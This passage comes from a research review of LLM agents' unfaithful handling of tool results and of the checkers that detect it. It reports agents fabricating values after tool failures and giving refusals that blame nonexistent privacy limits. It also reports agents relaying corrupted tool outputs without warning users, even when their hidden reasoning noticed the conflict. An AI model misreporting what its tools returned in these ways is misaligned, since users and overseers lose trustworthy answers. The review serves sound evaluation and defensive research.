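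The judge's labels seem sound, since a human annotator who could not see them agreed on 15 of the 16 refusals that the judge had labeled unfaithful. Singh also proposes a simple detector that flags a reply if the tool result is empty or malformed and the reply contains a term such as "privacy" or "not authorized". It raised no false alarms on the replies to the neutral prompt, but it missed the only unfaithful refusal among them, in which the model blamed the limits of its functions. An operator whose real instructions include privacy rules would also have to adjust the terms, because some refusals containing them would be correct.

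### Real files and databases

Stubs show how a model reacts to a particular result, but not how often real tools produce it. They also tend to leave the model no other way to find the answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files, databases and a local web server. Some faults came from the system, such as a file that the operating system blocked the agent from opening, and a program injected the others. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the answer, so an agent could still succeed after the first tool call failed.

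The four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge compared each final answer with the correct one.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. Counting only correct answers would have hidden most of the difference in fabrication.

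Here too, signalled failures mostly led to honest reports, but not always. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabrication, whereas Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies to signalled failures with their operator-style prompt. One reason may be that the agents had other data from which to build a wrong answer. Another is that Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong value stated as fact as a fabrication, even if it results from a calculation error.

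In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at a fixed point in each task. Models fabricated in 16.0% of runs after an explicit denial, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 35.2% after partial data that looked complete. The choice of model also mattered. After a denial, DeepSeek never fabricated, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 33% of runs. A clear error message may therefore be enough to prevent fabrication in a stronger model but not in a weaker one.

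Kaynar and colleagues also instructed the agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file and from 13% to 7% when a tool required a login. It did not fall when a tool returned partial data, presumably because the agents had not noticed the missing data. Preventing the agents from reasoning before they acted raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%.

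### Results that contradict memory

A tool can also work properly and return a value that the model does not expect. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool result deliberately differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 tasks are controls that the model should answer without a tool, such as a question about how a financial concept works.

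In this experiment, the model first decides whether to call a tool, then receives the prepared result and writes its answer. Under the finance prompt, it must treat the tool result as the truth, even if it is surprising, and never replace it with a remembered value. A reply that ignores the $247.83 would therefore be ungrounded, even if it were closer to the real share price.

Replies to the 750 tasks receive one of four labels:

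- Correct: the model calls the expected tool and reports its result faithfully.
- Tool-Skip: the model makes no valid call.
- Result-Ignore: the model calls the tool but does not use what it returned.
- Output-Fabrication: the model calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a date or statistic.

For control questions, a rule-based program and two judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each choose the label "correct", "unnecessary tool use" or "wrong answer", and the majority wins. If all three disagree, the program's label stands.

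The table gives results for eight of the 19 models in the main comparison. The last column shows the number of correct replies divided by the number of replies in which the model made a valid call.

| Model | Correct | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Correct after a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 94% |
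| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 60% |

Most failures happened before the model had a result to report. When they called the tool, all the models except the two Llamas used its result correctly in at least 91% of cases, even though the result contradicted what they probably remembered. The ranking therefore mainly reflects whether models called the tool, and is a poor guide to how often they misreport its results.

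A skipped call does not always produce a hallucination either, because the label also covers refusals, but it can involve a serious one. Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison made no valid calls, yet some of their answers gave plausible values and named a tool as the source. Execution records can expose this kind of invention. Frequent tool use does not guarantee grounded replies either. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for 98% of the control questions but ignored the result in almost a third of the tasks that needed one.

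The two judges agreed with each other more closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.77) than either did with the rule-based program (about 0.65). The program checks whether the answer contains the expected value, so it can reject a faithful paraphrase. The judges outvoted it on 8.4% of labels. These figures only measure agreement among the three, so they don't show errors that all three share.

The program's strictness may also exaggerate the differences between subjects. With the two Llama models excluded, the typical model ignored the tool result in 12.2% of finance tasks but only 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, according to the program's labels. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company valuations compete with the tool's figures. But the program and the judges agreed least on finance tasks, perhaps because a model can write a large sum of money in many ways. Some of the apparent errors may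 therefore be correct figures in a different format.

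## Tool results that are incomplete or wrong

Suppose the traveller asks how many flights leave for Rome on Friday. The airline runs 26, but its tool lists at most ten per search and begins its output with "Found 10 flights". The assistant replies that there are ten. It called the right tool with the right date and repeated the result accurately, so a judge with the full trace would probably pass the reply even though the number is wrong. Unlike an error message or an empty field, this output gives the model no sign of a problem.

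### Whether such a reply is a hallucination

Under the definitions used so far, a faithful report of a wrong result is grounded and therefore not a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead define a hallucination as an incorrect answer that expresses no uncertainty, because such an answer gives the reader no cue to check it. Under this definition, the reply about ten flights would be a hallucination wherever the number came from. The field has not settled on this definition. When Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, only 35% of the papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

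The disagreement is about which reference world to use, a choice that Liu and colleagues want every evaluator to specify. In one of their examples, a model summarises a news article about a company's earnings, and they stipulate that the article is complete and authoritative. An evaluator who compares replies with tool results makes the same assumption about those results, often without stating it, and is testing the model. If the reference world is instead the airline's database, of which the model can view only the part in the tool result, the answer "ten" is false, and the evaluation tests the whole service.

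The first choice is better for locating faults, since the tool is mainly what needs fixing here. But it can give a perfect grounding score to an assistant that misinforms its users. An evaluator who can check the facts should therefore count grounded but false claims separately.

The first choice still leaves some room for judgment. "The search returned ten flights" is both grounded and true, but "The airline runs ten flights" also assumes that the search listed every flight. Under the AIS standard, the second claim passes if an ordinary hearer would attribute it to the tool. Many would if the output said "Found 10 flights", but fewer would if it began "Showing the first 10 flights". Whether a claim counts as grounded can therefore depend on how a programmer worded the tool's output.

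### Four defects in an archive's tools

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies this problem in a working research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York, whose digitized archive holds 17,807 historical documents. The assistant queries the archive through tools, each with a formatter, the code that turns the tool's internal result into the text the model reads. The tools worked correctly, but their formatters left out facts the model needed. Jeffries sorted these defects into four families.

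| Family | What the tool did | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Searched only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field | "Searched the FULL text" | No match "in the SEARCHED PORTION", with the limit |
| Completeness | Fetched 20 of 4,772 matching documents | "Found 20 document(s)" | "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" |
| Uncertainty | Estimated a page number from a match's position in the text | "page 8 of 14" | "ESTIMATED page 8 of 14" |
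| Provenance | Returned a document number that could pass for a scan number | "[1064]" | "[doc:1064]" |

The scope defect could make the assistant wrongly say that a word did not appear in a document. Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit of 1,000,000 characters, and in seven of them at least one word appeared only after the limit. One such word began 72 characters past it. The completeness defect was more common. For 90 years, more documents matched than one search could return, and for 1920 the tool left out 4,752 documents.

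A reviewer caught the uncertainty defect before it reached users, so Jeffries recreated it for the experiment. The provenance defect reached users in production. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items, so requesting a scan by document number almost always succeeds but returns the wrong scan. In one incident, the assistant cited a document number as a scan number, which gave the user a valid-looking reference to the wrong item.

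### The same result in two wordings

To measure the effect of the formatters, Jeffries built 40 cases, ten per family. Each case is a real tool call with a known correct answer and two versions of the result, one with misleading wording and one with clear wording. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every case five times under each wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. Jeffries told the models in the prompt that the user could not see the tool result. For each case, he listed in advance the claims an answer must not make, because the database contradicted them or the evidence could not support them. Two models graded the answers, and a human settled the 53 instances where they disagreed or one of them gave no valid grade.

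Eight of the cases served to refine the grading instructions. The main results come from the other 32, with 120 answers per family and wording.

| Family | Unsupported claims, misleading wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% | 92 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 62 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 80 |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 6 |

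The completeness rate started lower because the rules allowed an answer to report that "the search returned 20" and penalised it only for giving a total for the whole archive. The remaining uncertainty errors arose partly because the clear wording labelled one page number as an estimate but not a second number derived from it, and some answers stated the second number as fact.

In the provenance cases, the user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link. Only 7 of the 120 answers under the clear wording stated that the output had no scan number. Jeffries concludes that better labels are not enough here and that the software should enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where it requires a scan number.

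The clear wordings mix disclosures with instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of disclosure. The published scope example is an extreme case. Its misleading version includes the line "You may tell the user the term does not appear" in the transcript, and its clear version includes "do NOT tell the user it is absent", so the comparison is partly between permission and prohibition. The published provenance example, by contrast, adds only the label "doc:". The lack of an instruction may partly explain why that family barely improved, as may the difficulty of a question that the output could not answer.

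The rates also come from a stress test. Jeffries chose cases where the defects mattered and gave the models one tool result, with no chance to search again. In real use, the assistant can make further calls, and its prompt includes warnings about some of these defects. The figures show how much wording can matter, but they don't measure how often it misleads users of the archive.

### "Supported" and "correct"

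Jeffries next tested whether judges would catch the errors. For each of the 40 cases, Jeffries wrote one false answer, such as a statement that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three judges saw that answer with each wording of the tool output and decided whether the output supported every claim, for a total of 240 verdicts. Because the answer stayed the same, any change in the verdict came from the wording.

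In the scope, completeness and uncertainty families, the judges accepted the false answer all 90 times under the misleading wording and rejected it all 90 times under the clear wording. In the provenance family, the clear wording reduced acceptance only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30. The judges were about as lenient with answers the models had actually written. Under the misleading wording, they accepted 95% of the faulty scope answers, 92% each of the faulty completeness and uncertainty answers, and 50% of the faulty provenance answers.

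A better judge would not solve this. If the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, the tool would still print "Found 20 document(s)", so the judge could not tell the two cases apart. The earlier identical-view argument about judges without the trace therefore also applies to judges with the full trace. A judge can use the trace to check whether the assistant reported the tool's output faithfully, but not whether that output was accurate about the database.

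A judge could still reject such an answer if someone supplied the missing facts. Jeffries tested this with 46 false answers that the models wrote in the scope and completeness families. Two judges assessed each answer under four conditions. They decided either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct, and they received either the tool output alone or the tool output plus verified facts the assistant had not seen.

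| Question to the judge | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

Changing the question alone did not help, because the judges had nothing to contradict the tool output. Adding the facts alone helped only partly, and the judges still accepted the answer in 61% of verdicts. A judge deciding whether an answer is supported may reasonably set aside facts that the assistant never had. The judges rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and had to use them.

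A developer who wants to know whether the model invents things should ask the judge whether an answer is "supported" and give it only what the model received. Someone who wants to know whether users get true answers should ask whether an answer is "correct" and give the judge outside facts. If the judge is asked about "supported" but also given outside facts, it is unclear what it is measuring. All 46 answers were false, so the control does not show how often a judge with extra facts would wrongly reject a true answer.

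Finding the missing facts is harder, because nobody can tell a judge about a limit they don't know exists. Jeffries wrote a short prompt that has a coding agent compare each formatter's text with what the code does. On an old copy of the archive's software, two coding agents each found both defects that were then live, and together they reported twelve more. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, the prompt helped uncover a tool that reported messages as not found when they were only older than the period it had searched. The project's maintainers accepted a fix. Jeffries already knew about the archive's defects when writing the prompt, so its success there is weaker evidence than the discovery in OpenClaw.

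### Results cut before the model reads them

The software that passes tool results to the model can also remove evidence. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems from records of operating-system activity. The software around the model cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut left the data in a broken format. The longest prompt filled under 6% of the model's capacity, so there was plenty of room for the full results.

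The cuts mostly removed information near the end of a result. In the cut results, a list near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a list near the end reached it in 4.7%. If an airline's tool returned the departure time first and the gate last, the same kind of cut would leave the time intact and remove the gate almost every time.

A log usually records only what the model received, so an evaluator cannot find this loss there. Sehgal and colleagues could measure it because their records held both the full result and the delivered text. An evaluator of grounding also needs both. The delivered text is the evidence pool, because the model could not rely on anything else. The full result shows whether an unsupported claim followed a real gap in the data or one that the surrounding software created.

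An agent can still reach the right answer when evidence is missing. In a controlled experiment, the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs when its tool output was cut and 14 of 15 when it was not, because the process was so active that it also appeared elsewhere. The cuts raised the typical number of tool calls from 53 to 68. On a larger recording where the faulty process did not stand out, the agent was right in none of 5 runs with the cuts and in 3 of 6 without them. There were too few runs to show how much the cuts reduce accuracy in general. Two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues inspected also cut tool output by position.

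### How often agents pass on wrong results

A tool can also return a complete result that is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), also listed as *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*, tested 14 models with three tools whose results the researchers had corrupted. For web search, another model rewrote real results to give a wrong answer. For a sub-agent, a second model that reads on the agent's behalf, the researchers replaced one main claim in a summary. For a tool that runs code, they multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor and sometimes reversed its sign.

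On average, agents gave the corrupted answer in 68% of cases with web search and in more than a third with each of the other tools. In some of these cases, the model did not know the correct answer anyway, so the researchers also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. On those questions, plausible corruptions overrode the correct answer in 56.4% of cases with web search, 33.5% with the code tool and 26.8% with the sub-agent.

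The override rate depended heavily on how plausible the wrong answer was. For search questions, a plausible wrong answer was one that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. The override rate fell to 26.8% when the search results instead gave an invented name or an absurd number, and to 6.6% when they gave the answer to an unrelated question. In a smaller test with 90 search questions, four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible wrong answers they received.

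It is debatable whether a model makes a mistake when it adopts a plausible but corrupted tool result. *ToolFailBench* rewards a model for reporting a surprising share price from a tool instead of the one it remembers, which is sensible because prices change. A model that always trusted its tools would report every result correctly on that benchmark, but it would also adopt every corrupted result in a test that included them. Within the conversation, an updated fact and a plausible error can look the same. In either case, the model can tell the user that the result conflicts with what it expected.

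Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the agents' answers that relayed a corrupted result included a warning. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

A model that doesn't warn the user may still have noticed a problem. In the code test, among the runs where Qwen3-30B-Think went on to adopt a plausible corruption, its reasoning mentioned some conflict or problem with the result in 88% and the correct value in 73%. It warned the user in none of these runs, and users usually can't see the reasoning. A judge that compares such a reply with the tool result will pass it, because the reply is grounded in that result.

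Prompts helped a little. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for the code tool, averaged over six models, and accuracy barely fell when the tool was right. Telling them to compare results with prior knowledge cut adoption for search further, to 68%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94% to 91%. Labeling search results as low in reliability cut adoption to 70%.

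### Checks that use independent evidence

Rechecking the data helps only if the second check uses better evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small data tables and altered the tools' output but not the tables. In their main example, the tool reports the highest revenue correctly but attributes it to the wrong store. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, such changes lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework.

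Tao and Yin then let agents retry 24 tasks, twice each, after a first attempt that had received corrupted data. When the retry received clean data, agents that started afresh were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the data were still corrupted, neither group was right in any of its 48 retries. In a separate experiment where later checks could also return corrupted data, agents made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

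*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* corrupted one important tool result in each of 3,175 runs and left all later results unaltered. Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8%, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong.

The same principle applies to an evaluator's checks. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about company filings and tested two ways of checking such answers. They took 60 passages from real filings and replaced one figure in each with a plausible wrong value, such as the true value multiplied by 1.18. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then answered a question about each altered figure, and all its answers were wrong.

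| Check | Condition for passing | Wrong answers flagged, Mistral-7B | Wrong answers flagged, DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | The answer's figure appears in the altered passage | 35% | 68% |
| Independent source | The answer's figure appears in the original passage | 77% | 90% |

The first check flags only answers whose figure does not appear in the passage, so it misses faithful copies of the planted figure. Checking for agreement among repeated answers did not help either. Five answers from Mistral-7B to the same question agreed about as often with altered passages (59%) as with the originals (55%), even though accuracy fell from 50% with the originals to zero with the altered passages.

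The 77% is an upper bound because the second check uses the original version of the passage that the researchers altered, whereas in practice an evaluator would first have to find an uncorrupted source. The check also establishes only that a number appears in the source. With unaltered passages, half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong and neither check reduced the number of undetected errors, presumably because the model had copied a different figure from the right passage. Testing whether a source supports the claim itself requires the methods of checkers that match claims to sources.

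In a live trial, the assistant made a similar error without any planted figure. A user asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, and the assistant reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. The figures came from a sample file about AMD, but the assistant's validator approved the answer because every number matched a note that the assistant's own code had computed. The notes gave the quarter and the amount but apparently not the company, much as the archive's tools gave a number without its type. Rajpurohit and colleagues propose comparing the company behind each note with the company in the question, which would have caught this error without a second source for the figures.

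## Checkers that match each claim to its source

As the NVIDIA answer showed, a matching number may belong to the wrong company, so a checker has to establish that a source supports the whole claim. If the reply names a source, the checker should also confirm that the source is the right one. Methods range from a simple text search to a second agent that investigates the trace.

### Matching values

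The simplest checker tests whether each number, date or code in the reply appears in the tool results. It is fast, always gives the same verdict on the same input, and catches a gate number such as B7 if no tool returned it. But it ignores what each value refers to. If the airline's tool returns a departure time of 14:20 and an arrival time of 16:35, the statement "your flight leaves at 16:35" will pass.

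*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in research papers written by AI agents. The papers come from a public benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. The agents' result files are also public and serve the same role here as tool results. The team labelled 256 numbers by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result that the agent's paper described, 47 appeared in the files only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear at all.

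Most of the unsupported numbers were therefore real values from the files that the papers attributed to the wrong thing. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for a new method, but that was the baseline run's score. Another gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call such errors misattribution. Under the definitions used here, they are hallucinations, because no file supports the claim as worded, but not fabrications, because the value has a source.

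Value matching accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first sample and 87% in the second. The result files are so large that almost any number matches something. When the researchers changed the final digits of the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files. A single flight record would produce far fewer chance matches, but a full timetable could produce many.

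The researchers' stricter checker also compares words. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words in a matching entry's field name and file path:

score = number of words in both C and E ÷ √(number of words in C or E × number of words in C)

The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human labels matched both verdicts.

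The strict checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable to the right result. Precision was also 92% without the decoys, so most of it came from the word comparison. The decoys mainly protect against invented values. With them, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong numbers, compared with 18.9% without them.

The tradeoff was a high number of misses, since 80 of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable. An evaluator who counted every uncertified number as a hallucination would be wrong about most of them. The checker is useful for settling some claims with little effort, but the rest need another method.

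### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a piece of evidence and a claim, and classifies whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Because it processes the words around a value, it can reject "your flight leaves at 16:35" when the evidence gives 16:35 as the arrival time. It can also accept a paraphrase that shares few words with the evidence.

*GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the 2024 checker MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4 at comparing claims with documents. In a later test on 495 human-labelled claims, a cheaper model and a leading one were about equally accurate but made different errors. Two equally accurate checkers may therefore not be interchangeable, because one may miss more unsupported claims while the other rejects more supported ones.

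An entailment model needs another program to split the reply into claims. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested a method in which an open language model split the answers and an entailment model gave the verdicts. The test used answers with increasing numbers of factual errors, so a good checker's score should fall as the errors increase. The study found this method an attractive alternative to one that relies on GPT-4o-mini. Judges that scored the answers directly generally tracked the errors less well.

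Many entailment models can read only a few hundred words at once, so a program must first select the relevant passage from a long tool result. Tools also often return bare fields such as "gate: null" instead of sentences, so the model may classify a claim as neither supported nor contradicted when the data clearly show which it is.

### Token-level classifiers

A token-level classifier marks the individual words of a reply that lack support. *LettuceDetect* (2025) introduced a widely copied design. It trained ModernBERT, a small model for reading text, on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based answers with the unsupported passages marked. The classifier reads the documents, the question and the answer, and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. It then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span.

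vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, which applies this design to tool results. vLLM is a project that develops software for running language models. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the assistant answers 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate runs three small models in turn:

1. A classifier reads the user's message and decides whether the reply needs checking. A request for a poem does not.
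2. A token-level classifier compares the reply with the tool results and marks "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment model compares each marked span with the tool results. It drops the flag if they support the span, and otherwise labels the span as contradicted or unverifiable.

The operator can then attach a warning to the reply or block it. According to vLLM, the whole process takes 76 to 162 milliseconds without a graphics processor, compared with two to five seconds for a GPT-4 judge.

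Speed comes at a cost in accuracy. vLLM reports an F1 score of 59% for the token-level classifier alone. F1 combines two measures:

- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- recall = correct flags ÷ all hallucinations
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. An evaluator can count whole claims or, as in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), individual tokens. HaluGate's classifier scored 59% because it missed nearly half of the hallucinations and a third of its flags were false. The entailment model can remove false flags, but it checks only the spans that the classifier flagged, so the full process misses at least as many hallucinations as the classifier does.

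HaluGate also takes its evidence only from tool results. If the operator's instructions allow free rebooking and the airline assistant correctly says so, HaluGate could flag the claim as unsupported. When no tool has run, it labels a factual reply as unverified.

Ivanov and colleagues found with *ToolHACE* that training on documents does not prepare a classifier well for tool results. The table gives F1 scores for locating the faulty words in a reply. "Contradicted values" disagree with the tool result, and "unsupported additions" are details that it does not contain.

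| Detector | Training data | Contradicted values | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None for this task | 51 | 69 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None for this task | 56 | 74 |
| ModernBERT-large | Documents (RAGTruth) | 11 | 55 |
| ModernBERT-large | Tool results (*ToolHACE*) | 59 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Documents (RAGTruth) | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Tool results (*ToolHACE*) | 72 | 83 |

After training on tool results, a model with two billion parameters beat the much larger prompted models. However, the same procedures produced the errors in the training and test sets, so the trained detectors may partly rely on patterns specific to those procedures. Ivanov and colleagues found one such pattern before the final version. In 99% of the replies that mentioned a nonexistent tool, the added sentence began "Would you like", so a detector could have learned to look for that phrase instead of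 checking the list of tools. They reworded these sentences and added similar ones to correct replies.

### Judges that read the evidence

A judge can compare a reply with the whole trace in a single prompt, without separate steps to select passages or compare values. It handles paraphrases and bare data fields better than a small classifier, but it can miss a mismatch, as happened in the refund-desk and office-task experiments.

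Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same weakness even after narrowing the evidence to three entries per number. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 those entries, the surrounding text and the human annotators' instructions. Claude recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the strict checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong source, while the strict checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Both methods accepted 52 of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. An evaluator could therefore let the strict checker certify the claims it can and use Claude to decide which of the remaining claims a person should examine first.

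How well a judge performs also depends on what it is asked to check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on whether a source was relevant (624 pairs) and whether it supported the facts (624 pairs), and found that no judge was best at both.

Developers can make a judge more careful by requiring evidence before the verdict. In the judge prompt for *ToolFailBench*, Soni asks for an exact quotation of the tool calls, then for a list of which values in the answer match the tool result and which do not appear in it. The judge must derive its label from this list by fixed rules and cite at least one item in its explanation. A developer who reads "the answer cites 42.8%, but the tool result contains no such figure" can check the verdict in seconds. The judge may still misquote, so a program should confirm that each quotation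 appears in the trace.

### Support and source ownership

Most of these checkers pool the evidence and test whether any of it supports a claim. This catches fabrications but misses claims attributed to the wrong source. Suppose a medical assistant reads a patient's chart and the abstract of a clinical trial, then writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." The abstract supports the finding about the drug, but the chart lists only diagnoses and medications. A checker that pools the two will pass the sentence, and a doctor might mistake the trial result for a fact about the patient.

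Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, built a checker that tests support and source ownership separately. It works on traces from assistants that use the Model Context Protocol, and it stores each piece of evidence as a triple:

evidence = (tool, source, text)

The chart and the abstract stay separate throughout. ProvenanceGuard then splits the reply into claims. It keeps numbers, dates and names exactly as written, along with any stated source, such as "according to the patient's chart".

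The next step, routing, picks the source most likely to support each claim. An embedding model turns the claim into a vector q, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each passage of each source. For a source s with n passages, ProvenanceGuard averages the passage vectors and chooses the source whose average points most nearly in the same direction as the claim:

- r(s) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n
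- cos(q, r) = (q · r) ÷ (|q| × |r|)
- chosen source = the s with the highest cos(q, r(s))

In the example, the claim about mortality should be closest to the abstract. High similarity does not prove that a source supports a claim, and a supporting source can have low similarity. The claim "The patient is Carla Mendoza" had a similarity of only 0.224 to the correct patient record.

An entailment model then compares the claim with the most relevant passage in the chosen source. ProvenanceGuard also checks protected values, such as doses, dates and identifiers. If the claim contains a protected value that the passage lacks, ProvenanceGuard rejects the claim even if the entailment model accepted it. This catches a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate sentence. If the entailment model leaves a claim undecided, ProvenanceGuard can accept it when structured data contain every protected value and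 enough of the claim's words.

A random forest, which takes a vote among 400 small decision trees, combines these signals into a probability that the chosen source supports the claim. Alvarez and colleagues trained it on 1,597 labelled claims and used another 367 to choose a threshold of 0.65. ProvenanceGuard blocks any claim below the threshold. The probability for Carla Mendoza's name was 0.9996 despite the low similarity.

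The final check, attribution, compares the chosen source with the one the reply states or implies. The claim about empagliflozin passes the support check because the abstract supports it, but fails the attribution check because the reply attributes it to the chart. ProvenanceGuard blocks the whole answer if any claim fails either check.

### How well ProvenanceGuard works

The main test used 361 claims from 40 medical traces. Two prompts to a small language model produced the first labels, and human experts reviewed them all. The right decision was to block 139 of the claims. The other four checkers, MiniCheck, RAGAS, AlignScore and SummaC, pool the evidence. In "Block F1", a blocked claim counts as a flag.

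| Checker | Precision | Recall | Block F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 67.3% | 99.3% | 0.802 |
| MiniCheck | 65.5% | 97.1% | 0.783 |
| RAGAS | 66.0% | 89.2% | 0.758 |
| AlignScore | 51.0% | 94.2% | 0.662 |
| SummaC | 43.3% | 43.9% | 0.436 |

ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 unsupported claims, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. This gives it a precision of 67.3%, a recall of 99.3% and an F1 of 0.802. A program that blocked every claim would have a precision of 38.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.556, which is still higher than SummaC's F1.

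ProvenanceGuard caught about three more unsupported claims than MiniCheck, a difference that is not statistically significant. ProvenanceGuard had also learned from traces of the same medical assistant, an advantage that a general-purpose checker like MiniCheck presumably lacked. MiniCheck is simpler and may be just as good at deciding whether any source supports a claim.

ProvenanceGuard also names the source of each claim. It chose the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one, but each of these claims had at most two candidates, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. Alvarez and colleagues therefore built a harder test with many similar sources, such as the charts of several patients with the same illness. On this test, the block F1 was 0.846, but ProvenanceGuard chose the right source only 50.3% of the time. It got both the source and its relation to the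 claim right for just 22.9% of claims, compared with 68.1% in the main test. When the wrong candidate was a similar chart or patient, it got both right for 12.7%.

The routing step probably explains part of this drop, because two charts about asthma have similar average vectors even if they belong to different people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced word overlap with the same embedding model in their number checker. With the threshold set for similar precision, the embedding version certified only 21 of 129 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. Exact names and identifiers matter more for this task than general similarity of meaning. An operator whose tools return many similar records should compare booking numbers or patient identifiers directly.

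ProvenanceGuard also caught all 50 misattributions that Alvarez and colleagues had inserted. Each was a single explicit swap between a patient record and the medical literature, which is the easiest kind to catch. The assistant rarely had a chance to confuse the two in the ordinary traces, so the study does not show how often misattribution happens in practice.

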